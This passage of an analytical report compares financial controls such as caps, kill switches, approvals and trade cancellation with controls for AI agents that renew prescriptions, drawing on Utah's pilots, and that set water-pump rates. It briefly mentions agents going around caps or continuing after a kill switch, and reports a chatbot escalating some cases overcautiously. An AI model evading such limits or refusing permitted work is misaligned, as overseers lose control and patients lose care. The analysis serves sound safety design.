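| Mandate with a responsible person | Control point; licensed firm | Nobody checks the mandate, or nobody answers for a breach |
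| Cap on the total | Harm in one unit; control point | The cap counts the wrong thing, or the agent goes around it |
| Approval breakpoint | Waiting does little damage | The delay does more harm than the mistakes would |
| Review after the action | Reversible mistakes; early outcomes | Staff find mistakes too late to repair them |
| Kill switch | Control point; safe stopping | The agent keeps acting, or the stop itself does harm |
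| Market-wide pause | Harm in one unit; shared control point; waiting does little damage | Nobody can agree when to pause, or activity moves elsewhere |
| Model validation | Early and frequent outcomes | Testers cannot tell a good agent from a lucky one |

Approval can work without a control point in software, because the agent can propose a refund that an employee then enters herself.

The test works best on one type of action at a time. The refund agent also writes emails, which a limit in euros doesn't control, so the bank might cap the agent's payments and use fixed templates for its emails.

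When a condition that a control needs is missing, a firm can sometimes create it. For example, the ten-minute hold on refunds makes mistakes reversible, and giving an agent its own key creates a control point. If the firm cannot create the condition, it needs a different control or should not let the agent take that action.

### How the conditions vary within finance

Even banks and brokers don't always meet all seven conditions. A trading firm can add up its losses in dollars, but a bank can't do the same for the harm from leaked records or unfairly refused loans. A bank can take a day to decide on a mortgage but not to approve a card payment.

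Some trading agents have no control point. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined academic designs for trading agents built on language models and found that none fully described hard limits or a means of interruption outside the model. One system took more than four minutes to decide, too long for the model to stop its own trading in a crash. The researchers then simulated a market with 400 agents, adding hard limits and a fast set of rules that could freeze new orders and cancel most waiting ones without consulting the language model. With all three models tested, these two controls removed the crashes that the agents had caused or amplified.

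The same paper advises that an agent that breaches a limit should stop trading and keep its shares. If many agents own the same stock and each sells on reaching its limit, the sales can push the price down and make other agents sell too. But stopping is not enough for a fund that has borrowed heavily, because its lenders can force it to sell. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) discusses a forced sale by the investment fund Situational Awareness, which reportedly followed its lenders' demand for more collateral. It recommends that someone other than the portfolio manager set a schedule in advance for reducing risk as losses or borrowing grow.

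According to the paper, a kill switch triggered by a model's low confidence would not have helped that fund, because people were making the trades. The principle behind the switch still applied, which was to reduce risk before someone else forces a sale at a worse price. Other industries can likewise work out what a control in finance achieves and find their own way to achieve it. They also have to check what happens if everyone uses the same method, since a hundred funds with identical schedules would sell at the same time.

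Some outcomes are also harder to check than others. A bank can check a refund the same day and a loan after a year, but financial crises are rare and differ from one another, so they provide little data for testing a model. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) treats this lack of data as a limit on what AI can do for the authorities that try to prevent crises.

### When a trade can be cancelled

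Stock markets can undo some mistakes. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* lets its officers cancel certain trades that brokers make away from an exchange, and the exchanges have similar rules. For shares priced between $25 and $50, an officer can cancel a trade made in the evening, after normal hours, if its price is at least 10% from the last one. The threshold is 20% for cheaper shares and 6% for more expensive ones. If a share last traded at $40 and an agent sold it that evening for $35, an officer could cancel the sale. A sale at $37 would stand, even if the agent had meant to sell a different company's shares.

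The officer should normally act within 30 minutes of learning about the trade, or before trading starts the next day in extraordinary circumstances. Speed matters because the buyer may already have resold the shares. When trades within five minutes involve 20 or more securities, the threshold rises to 30%, partly because so many cancellations could unsettle the market further.

During normal hours, most trades in shares with price bands are not open to review, because the bands should already have blocked extreme prices. FINRA (2022) proposed this narrower scope when it made its pilot rules permanent. Exceptions include trades outside the bands caused by a broker's technical fault, which the broker must certify as genuine. Regulators have thus replaced much of their power to cancel trades with a check that works before a trade happens.

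Cancelling trades would not have rescued the firms in the earlier sections. After Knight Capital's failure in 2012, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight bore the loss on the rest.

### When a payment is final

Mistakes are much harder for banks to correct on FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *Operating Circular No. 8* (2022), a payment becomes final when the service records it in the banks' accounts or notifies the receiving bank, whichever happens first. Lead Bank tells its customers that neither FedNow nor RTP, a similar private network, supports reversals. A bank can ask for the money back but may not get it.

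The main checks therefore come before settlement. FedNow first sends the details to the receiving bank, which can accept or reject the payment. If the bank has good reason to think its customer is not entitled to the money, it can also "accept without posting", which means taking the payment but not yet crediting the customer. It should then finish investigating by midnight on the next working day, and it must promptly return the money if it rejects the payment.

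Banks also have more limits to choose from than they did when FedNow began. In 2025 the service introduced thresholds for the value and frequency of payments, which each bank can set separately for different groups of customers, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit*. These thresholds have mattered more since November 2025, when the maximum for a single payment rose from $1 million to $10 million. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow Service will raise transaction limit to $10 million* (2025) notes that banks can still set lower limits of their own.

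A cryptocurrency transfer often has no receiving bank that could hold it. Once the network confirms it, usually only the person who controls the receiving address can send the money back. Some companies that issue stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of a currency, can freeze them, but a sender cannot count on that.

| | Exchange trade | FedNow payment | Cryptocurrency transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
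| Who can undo it? | An exchange or FINRA, if the price was far enough off | Nobody, though the recipient may return the money | Usually only the recipient |
| Last good chance to stop a mistake | Shortly after the trade, in some cases | Before settlement, or while the receiving bank holds the money | Before the sender signs |
| Controls that matter most | Price bands and size limits, with cancellation as a backup | Low limits for each type of customer, and checks by the receiving bank | Approved addresses, two people's signatures and a small balance |

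A small balance is a simple hard limit. If an agent controls a cryptocurrency wallet that holds €500, and nothing refills it automatically, the agent cannot lose more than €500 from it, however fast it acts.

The finality of a payment also doesn't determine who bears the loss. If a thief sends a customer's money through FedNow, nobody can reverse the payment, but she may still have a claim for compensation against her own bank. Lost money is easy to compensate because the bank can replace exactly what she lost.

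Researchers have begun to classify agents' actions similarly, by how easily they can be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) separates actions that a later action can offset, such as a mistaken notice that can be followed by a correction, from irreversible ones, such as completed financial settlements. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into five classes and, by default, asks for approval in the three that are hardest to undo. Used alone, such a rule could require approval for a final payment of €5 as readily as for one of €5 million. The paper avoids this by using reversibility alongside limits and judgements of severity rather than in place of them.

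Few agents can repair their own mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents, found that only 27 offered any way to roll back what an agent had done. Even fewer offered a way to undo an effect outside the agent's own system, such as a payment.

### The case for borrowing financial regulation

Some proposals for regulating AI would copy finance's institutions as well as its controls. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US standards body modelled on FINRA. Leading AI companies would fund it, according to Fortune (2026). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

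*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) argues that a self-regulatory body modeled on FINRA could write rules faster and with more expertise than a government agency. Membership would be compulsory, and a government supervisor could veto the body's rules or write its own if the body failed to act. To prevent industry capture, Thomas would give independent governors a majority on the board, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

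In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills favors having public servants supervise developers directly, as they do banks. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and delay a release if they found a serious risk. This would let them learn about a fast-changing technology before writing detailed rules. Wills accepts that supervisors might defer to the companies, use their discretion arbitrarily or become targets for hackers.

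Both proposals would supply the licensed firm and the supervisor. They would not supply the other six conditions, and the lack of a common unit of harm is especially awkward. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, tries to create one by adapting Basel III, the international standards that require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. His measure of a model's potential harm multiplies its effective training compute by scores between 0 and 1 for its autonomy and its reach:

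**compute at risk = compute × autonomy × reach**

A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy score of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 would score 10. If its developer connected it to twice as many systems, the score would rise to 20 and the developer would have to do more testing or tighten restrictions. An isolated model would score almost zero, so Mehta adds a minimum reach for the most capable models.

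The score is easy to calculate but hard to verify. Banks have lowered their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions, and Mehta expects AI companies to try the same with his scores. He suggests standard scoring tables and outside audits. He also lists where the comparison with banking fails: auditors have no balance sheet to check a model's capability against, markets don't continuously reprice a developer's risk, and no central bank can contain the damage afterwards. He acknowledges that ratios and tiers could give false assurance.

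### The case against, and the lesson of 2008

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think a body like FINRA could work but warn against letting AI companies pay for their own assessments. Before 2008, companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the crisis damaged trust in the ratings. They also say there is no settled science for measuring the risks of advanced AI. They would fund the safety standards from outside the industry and certify a company's monitoring process, because a test of one model soon goes out of date.

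The Cato Institute objects that US constitutional law requires the government to oversee a private regulator that can bind companies against their will. The stronger this oversight is, the more it brings back the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

A broader objection is that finance's record before 2008 makes it a poor model for anyone. In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech (2026) describes a "shadow banking" sector of about $60 trillion that did much of what banks do, almost entirely out of regulators' sight. He still regards the reforms after the crisis as the closest thing to a manual for regulating AI. He says AI is harder to regulate, because financial supervisors could agree on stability as a goal, while governments disagree about how to weigh privacy, competition and innovation.

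The repairs did not prevent every later failure. In the spring of 2023, regulators closed three of the four largest banks ever to fail in the United States (Tarullo, 2026, *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*). Paech finds some encouragement in the episode because regulators handled Silicon Valley Bank's collapse with procedures they had prepared in advance, whereas in 2008 they had to improvise.

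The financial crisis is strong evidence against trusting finance to control risk across a whole system, but we can learn little from it about limits on single transactions. In 2007 a bank could correctly block a duplicate payment while holding billions of dollars of mortgage securities whose risk it had misjudged. The Citigroup and Knight cases are better evidence about transaction limits, which worked only where they could block an order.

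*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI between checking one firm's model and controlling many agents that share a model. In its analysis, the average loss in the worst cases cannot fall below a certain level, no matter how many agents share the model.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for this problem. If transactions between agents suddenly multiplied, for example, the system could raise transaction costs, slow particular agents or, in the worst case, pause all non-essential activity. The proposal assumes that the agents work inside a controlled market where someone can impose the pause. An industry without such a market could still use caps and kill switches to contain one firm's agent, but it would remain exposed if all its firms bought the same faulty model.

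## What transfers to healthcare

Many people take the same medicines for years, and a clinician has to renew their prescriptions every few months. Suppose a group of clinics gives this job to an AI agent, which receives 300 requests a day, mostly for blood pressure, cholesterol and asthma drugs. The agent checks the patient's identity and last prescription, asks about side effects and new illnesses, and then either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or passes the request to a clinician.

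The work looks much like the refund agent's, but the renewal agent meets fewer of the seven conditions on which finance's controls depend.

| Condition | Does the renewal agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Harm adds up in one unit | No. A stroke and a rash have no common unit |
| Actions pass a control point | Yes. The prescribing system and the pharmacist come between the agent and the patient |
| Waiting does little damage | Only while the patient has tablets left |
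| Stopping is safe | Only if clinicians or pharmacists can take over |
| Mistakes can be reversed | Only until the patient takes the drug |
| Outcomes appear soon and often | No. Damage may take months to show |
| A licensed firm answers to a supervisor | Partly. Doctors and pharmacists hold licences, but the software's maker usually does not |

Limits on individual prescriptions should transfer well because the prescribing system can check each prescription before the pharmacy receives it. The other controls need more changes.

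### Dose limits that hospitals already use

For years, hospitals have used hard and soft limits in infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a vein at a set rate. A "smart" pump compares the rate a nurse enters with the limits in its drug library.

*Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) examined 35,738 infusions given in 2023 at a hospital in Bogotá. The pumps blocked 5,589 entries outside a hard limit, and staff overrode soft limits 9,995 times. Someone entered 200 milligrams an hour for the sedative midazolam, which had a maximum of 15 milligrams an hour. The highest entry for noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, was 350 times the maximum.

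An older study of newborns in intensive care shows more clearly what happened after each warning. Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, analysed three years of pump records:

| Limit exceeded | Attempts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soft maximum | 10,168 | Staff overrode 79% of the warnings and changed or cancelled 2,093 infusions |
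| Hard maximum | 160 | The pumps blocked them all, including doses up to 29 times the maximum |

Not every block prevented an injury. Of the 20 hard stops the researchers checked, 15 were real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses may have been running the pump fast to fill its tube before treatment.

The soft limits did better than Citigroup's, which blocked no part of the mistaken order. A nurse sees one warning about one baby's drug, while the trader saw a list of 711 warnings. Some overrides were probably correct too, since many of the doses were only 20% to 50% above the soft maximum.

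The limits work only if staff use the drug library. In Bogotá, staff ran 34% of infusions in a basic mode without it, and 13% in the newborn unit, partly because the library lacked some fluids that nurses needed. An agent's designers should expect staff to bypass a permitted list that leaves out common drugs.

A stand-alone smart pump also can't check a dose against the doctor's order, so it can miss one that is wrong for the patient but normal for the drug. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* describes an earlier hospital survey that found 37 infusions at the wrong rate and 14 of the wrong drug. The surveyors estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors.

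### Limits for the renewal agent

The clinics could start with these settings. The numbers are illustrative, and the clinics' own doctors and pharmacists would have to choose the real ones.

| Control | Setting |
|---|---|
| Permitted drugs | 20 long-term drugs in five groups, with no controlled drugs or injections |
| Dose | The dose a clinician last prescribed, and never above a ceiling (40 mg a day for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug) |
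| Supply | 90 days at a time, and 180 days in total before a clinician must see the patient |
| Blood tests | For lisinopril, kidney and potassium results from the past 12 months |
| Clinician decides | New symptoms, pregnancy, a drug that interacts, conflicting records, or a request from the patient |
| Early cases | A clinician reviews the first 300 renewals in each drug group before the pharmacy receives them |

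The two dose checks catch different mistakes. If the agent misreads 5 mg as 50 mg, both checks block the prescription. If it doubles the dose to 10 mg, only the comparison with the last prescription catches the error. If the record wrongly lists 50 mg, only the 40 mg ceiling catches it. A clinician can renew prescriptions for patients who properly take more than 40 mg. The clinics should first test the limits with deliberate errors. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* reports such a test, with pumps programmed at rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high for two imaginary babies.

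The figure of 300 early reviews comes from the earlier calculation for the refund agent. If 300 cases contain no serious error, they are evidence that the serious error rate is below about 1 in 100. At 300 reviews per group, five groups need 1,500 reviews, which take 100 hours at four minutes each. A group with three requests a day would take 100 days to finish.

In healthcare, the loss bound is the number of patients a fault could affect. If the agent renews 216 prescriptions a day without a clinician and nobody notices a fault for three days, 648 patients may receive the wrong drug or dose. The clinics can't say how much harm that would cause, but they can limit how long it lasts by supplying 30 days of medication at a time instead of 90. Someone would then look at each prescription again within a month, but there would be three times as many renewals.

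### Utah's thresholds

Utah has tried limiting what a medical chatbot can do without a physician. In January 2026 the company Doctronic launched a chatbot there that renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, bars the chatbot from starting a new drug or changing a dose. The chatbot must pass a case to a physician if the records conflict, the case is too complex or the patient asks.

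The state later approved a second pilot, run by Legion Health and limited to psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave that pilot numerical pass marks, which the Doctronic agreement lacks.

| Stage | Doctronic's original agreement | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews every case before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement |
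| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random monthly sample |

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic must now complete 250 reviewed prescriptions in each drug group before that group can advance. This is better than requiring 250 in total, which might have included 150 for cholesterol and only two for a blood thinner.

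Even Legion's pass marks leave some doubt about an agent's true disagreement rate. An agent can pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3.6%. If it had nine disagreements in the next 1,000, that figure would fall to about 1.6%.

Utah's office has also proposed extra checks for riskier drugs. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) includes these:

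| Drug | Main concern | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Bleeding | Questions about bleeding before each renewal, current blood tests, a physician visit at about day 90, then a review twice a year |
| Chlorthalidone | Disturbed salt levels | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |
| Long-term prednisone | Blood sugar, bones and adrenal glands | A physician visit at day 60, then every quarter |
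| Flecainide | Heart rhythm | Remove it from the list |

The state has since removed flecainide from the list. The other proposals are hard to reconcile with the memo's claim that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. A yes-or-no list was evidently too crude, and a rule that ties each drug to a test and a date is closer to what a good clinician does.

### Utah's results so far

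In May the state published results for the first five months, when physicians were reviewing every case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* give the percentages. Applied to 1,000 requests, they would mean:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
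| AI recommended renewal, and only a second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician thought this too cautious | 87 |

The first physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Counting the second physicians raises this to 97%, but they reviewed only cases where the first had wanted more information, so they could only raise the score. If the two pilots measure agreement in the same way, neither figure would meet Legion's first pass mark.

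The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a recent fall, the reviewer might not know about it either. Citibank's three approvers had the same weakness, since they all looked at the same form. A better test would give some reviewers the patient's full medical record. Utah's memo recommends only encouraging patients to share their records, because many have no regular doctor, and pharmacists and emergency departments often prescribe without full records. But the memo also acknowledges that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness.

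About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its system and physicians as minor to moderate at most. An outside team found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, and the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet. After seven months, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would perform without them.

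The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement too late, and it called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, citing the physician reviews, which address the concern only for the first stage.

It is also unclear who would be held responsible for a mistake later. Utah's office says a licensed physician's name is on every renewal, but under the signed agreement the state will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that relied on the AI. Patients can still sue. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the May memo proposed deleting that clause. The office now says companies in the pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

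### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

An approval breakpoint depends on the clinician paying attention. Prescribing software already warns clinicians about allergies, interactions and unusual doses, but they may override more than 90% of medication alerts, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026).

Too many clinical decision support alerts are useless. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) reports that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug interaction alerts. It also describes a medical centre where clinicians received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which reviewers later judged insignificant. The centre redesigned the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%.

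Clinicians seem to override alerts less often when the alerts are more selective. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied a warning for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine, so how well an alert works can depend on the department.

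An override can also be a sensible decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) advises managers not to judge alerts by their override rate alone.

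By this standard Utah's escalations look good, because physicians considered 69% of them appropriate. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. There is little reason to hurry that change, because at Utah's rates the clinics would get about 26 overcautious escalations a day, which together would take a clinician under two hours.

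### Where patients differ from payments

A bank can cap refunds at €200,000 a day and treat some mistakes as a cost of business. That approach doesn't work for a clinic, where mistakes can cause strokes or internal bleeding, and renewing one patient's prescription on time doesn't make up for harming another.

Utah's memo weighs total benefits against total harms. It cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed. This is a fair argument for allowing a trial, though a renewal agent can help only some of those people. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, including its cost. But the total doesn't work as a limit on an agent that is already running. The clinics need a trigger that a single case can set off. Utah has one for its pilots in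 which AI recommends new treatments. A severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing everything.

Delay can also injure patients. The refund bank's safest default was to hold a doubtful payment until someone reviewed it. Apixaban prevents blood clots, so renewing it for a patient who has started to bleed could be fatal, but letting her run out could cause a stroke. The clinics therefore need a deadline for each escalated request, based on how many tablets the patient has left. If she has two days' supply, a clinician should phone her the same day.

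Many harms appear slowly. The licensing board warned that patients might stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment "for months or years" (Cabrera, *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*, 2026). Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Doctors also use renewals to bring patients in for other checks (Stanford Law School, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). Utah accepts in its memo that a text conversation with an AI cannot replace a physical examination, and the 180-day limit is meant to preserve in-person visits.

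### When the clinics stop the agent

The prescribing system can easily block the renewal agent by rejecting its requests, but looking after the patients who are waiting for renewals is harder.

Suppose clinicians can spare eight hours a day for renewals. At four minutes each, they can handle 120 of the 300 daily requests, so the backlog grows by 180 a day. If they work in order, someone who asks on the seventh day will wait about ten and a half days. At that point, patients who ask with ten days of tablets left will start to run out before their renewal is handled. The clinics therefore have about a week to repair the agent or find more staff, and they should move patients with few tablets to the front of the queue from the first day.

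Utah's pharmacists can provide another fallback. State rules let them dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, either as a 30-day supply or in the quantity last dispensed. This would cover most patients for a month, provided the pharmacy has the prescription on file.

US hospitals must already plan for computer failures, and many keep paper forms and backup copies of records. A hospital that can work without its electronic records should also be able to work without one agent during a short outage, but such plans often fail in practice. In *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018) studied 76 safety reports linked to system outages. In nearly half, staff had not followed the downtime procedures or the hospital had none.

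Staffing is the larger worry. Oskowitz hopes that AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients. A clinic that grows that much will no longer have enough staff to carry out its downtime plan. Before adding patients, it should calculate how many its staff could serve without the agent.

### Approving changes in advance

A bank's own validator can approve a new version of a model, but US medical device law gives the regulator a larger role. Since 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself. In guidance finalised for AI in December 2024, the FDA asks makers to describe each planned change, explain how they will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. Under an approved plan, the maker can release a change without a new application if the change passes those tests.

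| | US bank guidance on models | FDA's preapproved changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the change? | Validators inside the bank | The FDA, in advance |
| What if the firm ignores the process? | No breach of the guidance is enforceable in itself | The maker may be selling an unauthorised device |
| Does it cover AI agents? | No | Yes, if the agent is a medical device |

For the renewal agent, a plan might let the maker reduce overcautious escalations. The maker would run the old and new versions on 3,000 past requests and release the new one only if clinicians found no additional unsafe renewals. Adding a group of drugs would fall outside the plan and require a new application. Banks could copy this for their agents by agreeing on the tests before anyone sees the results.

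The approach would also address a concern of Stanford's Michelle Mello, who warns that a vendor may change a tool substantially after approval without the same scrutiny. But it would help only if the FDA treats the agent as a device. Doctronic regards its system as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The agency says it has not authorised any AI chatbots.

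### A sepsis model that did worse than its maker claimed

Hospitals have already learned that a maker's own figures can be very misleading. Epic, a large supplier of patient record software, sold a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

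Researchers measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it flagged 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

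In 2022 STAT, a health news site, reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The new version relied less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, which happens only once someone suspects an infection. Epic also advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. A later Michigan study of the original version, by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), found that the model's score fell to 0.53 when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered a blood culture, because it had mostly been recognising what doctors already suspected.

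Doctronic's pre-launch evidence had a similar gap. In its proposal to Utah, the company said its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of cases, but its own study covered 500 urgent-care consultations and no renewals. Utah has since begun an independent review. To be useful, the review should compare the system with clinicians who have full records, then follow the patients for at least six months and count hospital admissions, missed doses and abnormal blood tests.

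## What transfers to power, water and other infrastructure

Suppose a water company lets an AI agent decide how fast to pump water from its treatment works to a storage tank above a town. The town uses 12,000 cubic metres a day, or 500 an hour on average, and the tank holds 6,000. The agent forecasts demand, looks up electricity prices and sends the pumps a new flow rate every 15 minutes, so that most of the pumping happens when power is cheap.

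The pump agent meets more of the seven conditions than the prescription agent does. Its settings have to pass through the pumps' own controller, sensors show the result within seconds, and the water company usually answers to a regulator. A late setting does little damage while the tank has water in it. But the harm from dry taps and the harm from a burst main can't be measured in a common unit, and nobody can reverse a burst. The company also can't switch off its pumps as readily as a bank can switch off refunds.

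### A specification for the pump agent

The company's engineers might start with these settings, which are illustrative:

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Permitted range | 300 to 800 cubic metres an hour |
| Maximum rate of change | 50 cubic metres an hour in any one minute |
| Pump starts | No more than four an hour, to protect the motors |
| Tank alarms | Below 40% full and above 85% full |
| Settings outside the range | A control-room operator may approve up to 900, for two hours at most |
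| Expiry | A setting lapses after 30 minutes unless the agent renews it |
| Fallback | The pumps move gradually to 500, and separate switches in the tank stop them when it is nearly full and start them when it is low |

The pumps' controller enforces all of this, so the limits hold even if the agent misreads its instructions.

Trading rules have no close equivalent of the limit on the rate of change. Moving water has momentum, and stopping it suddenly sends a pressure wave through the pipe:

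**pressure rise = density of water × speed of the wave × change in the water's speed**

A pressure wave travels through an iron main at roughly 1,000 metres a second. If water flowing at 1 metre a second stops at once, the pressure rises by 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 pascals, or 10 bar, which is more than many mains normally carry. A sudden jump between two safe pump settings can therefore burst the pipe. If the flow changes by 50 cubic metres an hour each minute, the pumps take ten minutes to go from the top of their range to the bottom, which is slow enough to avoid a dangerous surge.

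The permitted range determines how long staff have to correct a mistake. If the agent pumps 800 cubic metres an hour overnight, when the town uses only 200, the tank gains 600 an hour. The high alarm sounds with 900 cubic metres of space left, so the tank overflows 90 minutes later. If the agent pumps 300 an hour in the morning, when the town uses 900, the tank runs dry four hours after the low alarm. Engineers call the time between a failure and the accident it would cause the process safety time. It serves the same purpose as the loss bound in finance, because the company has to notice and correct the fault before that time runs out.

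Google has used a similar arrangement since 2018, when it let software from DeepMind control the cooling in some of its data centres. The software chooses settings every five minutes, and the local control system checks them against its own limits. Operators can take back control at any time. The software is closer to a trading algorithm than to an AI agent, but the same checks would work on a flow rate chosen by an agent.

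### Hard limits older than algorithmic trading

Engineers built independent hard limits long before financial regulators required them. Steam boilers had safety valves in the 18th century. A spring or weight holds the valve shut until the steam reaches a set pressure, and then the valve opens even if the operator wants it shut.

A safety instrumented system does the same job with electronics. The waterworks might use one for chlorine, which disinfects water in small doses and is harmful in large ones. An ordinary controller, or an agent, sets the dose. The safety system has three parts:

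1. **Sensors** measure the chlorine in the water leaving the works.
2. **A logic solver**, a small dedicated computer, compares the reading with a fixed limit.
3. **Valves and pump controls** act if the reading is too high. The dosing valve closes, the pumps slow to a stop, and the town draws on the tank.

The pumps stop too, because closing the valve alone would send undisinfected water to the tank. A spring holds the valve shut if it loses power or its signal, so the most common failures leave it in the safe position.

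Engineers keep the safety system separate from the ordinary controller, with its own sensors, computer and valve. If both used the same chlorine sensor and it stuck at a normal reading, the controller would keep adding chlorine and the safety system would not detect the excess. Separation also protects against attackers, as long as staff maintain it. In 2017, hackers at a Saudi petrochemical plant reached the safety controllers. Staff had left a physical key on the controllers in the position that allows reprogramming.

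### How reliable the safety system has to be

The International Electrotechnical Commission first published IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic safety systems, in 1998, twelve years before the SEC adopted the market access rule. IEC 61511 adapts IEC 61508 for process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both standards require designers to work out how often a dangerous event would happen without the safety system, decide how often they can tolerate it, and build a system reliable enough to reduce the frequency to that level.

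Suppose the ordinary controller would badly overdose the water once in five years, and operators responding to an alarm would catch nine out of ten overdoses. That leaves one every 50 years. If the company will tolerate one in 10,000 years, then:

**permitted chance of failure when needed = (1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 50) = 0.005**

The safety system may fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed. The standards group such requirements into four safety integrity levels. For systems that rarely have to act, the levels are:

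| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The chlorine system needs level 2. Reaching that level depends partly on how often staff test the valve, because a valve that has stuck open looks normal until someone tries to close it. The average chance that the valve is stuck is about half the yearly failure rate multiplied by the years between tests. If it sticks once in 50 years and staff test it annually, the chance is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.01, which is too high. Testing every three months cuts the chance to 0.0025 and leaves some room for failures in the sensors and the computer.

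If an agent replaces the controller and makes the same mistake twice a year, the safety system's permitted chance of failure falls to 0.0005. The company then needs a level 3 system, which is much more demanding to build and maintain. It can't justify a weaker one with an impressive demonstration of the agent. Using the earlier shortcut of dividing 3 by the failure rate, the company would have to watch the agent for 15 years without an overdose to show that overdoses happen less often than once in five years. IEC 61511 limits such claims even for ordinary controllers. Designers may not assume that a controller fails dangerously less often than about once in 11 years unless it was itself built to the standard.

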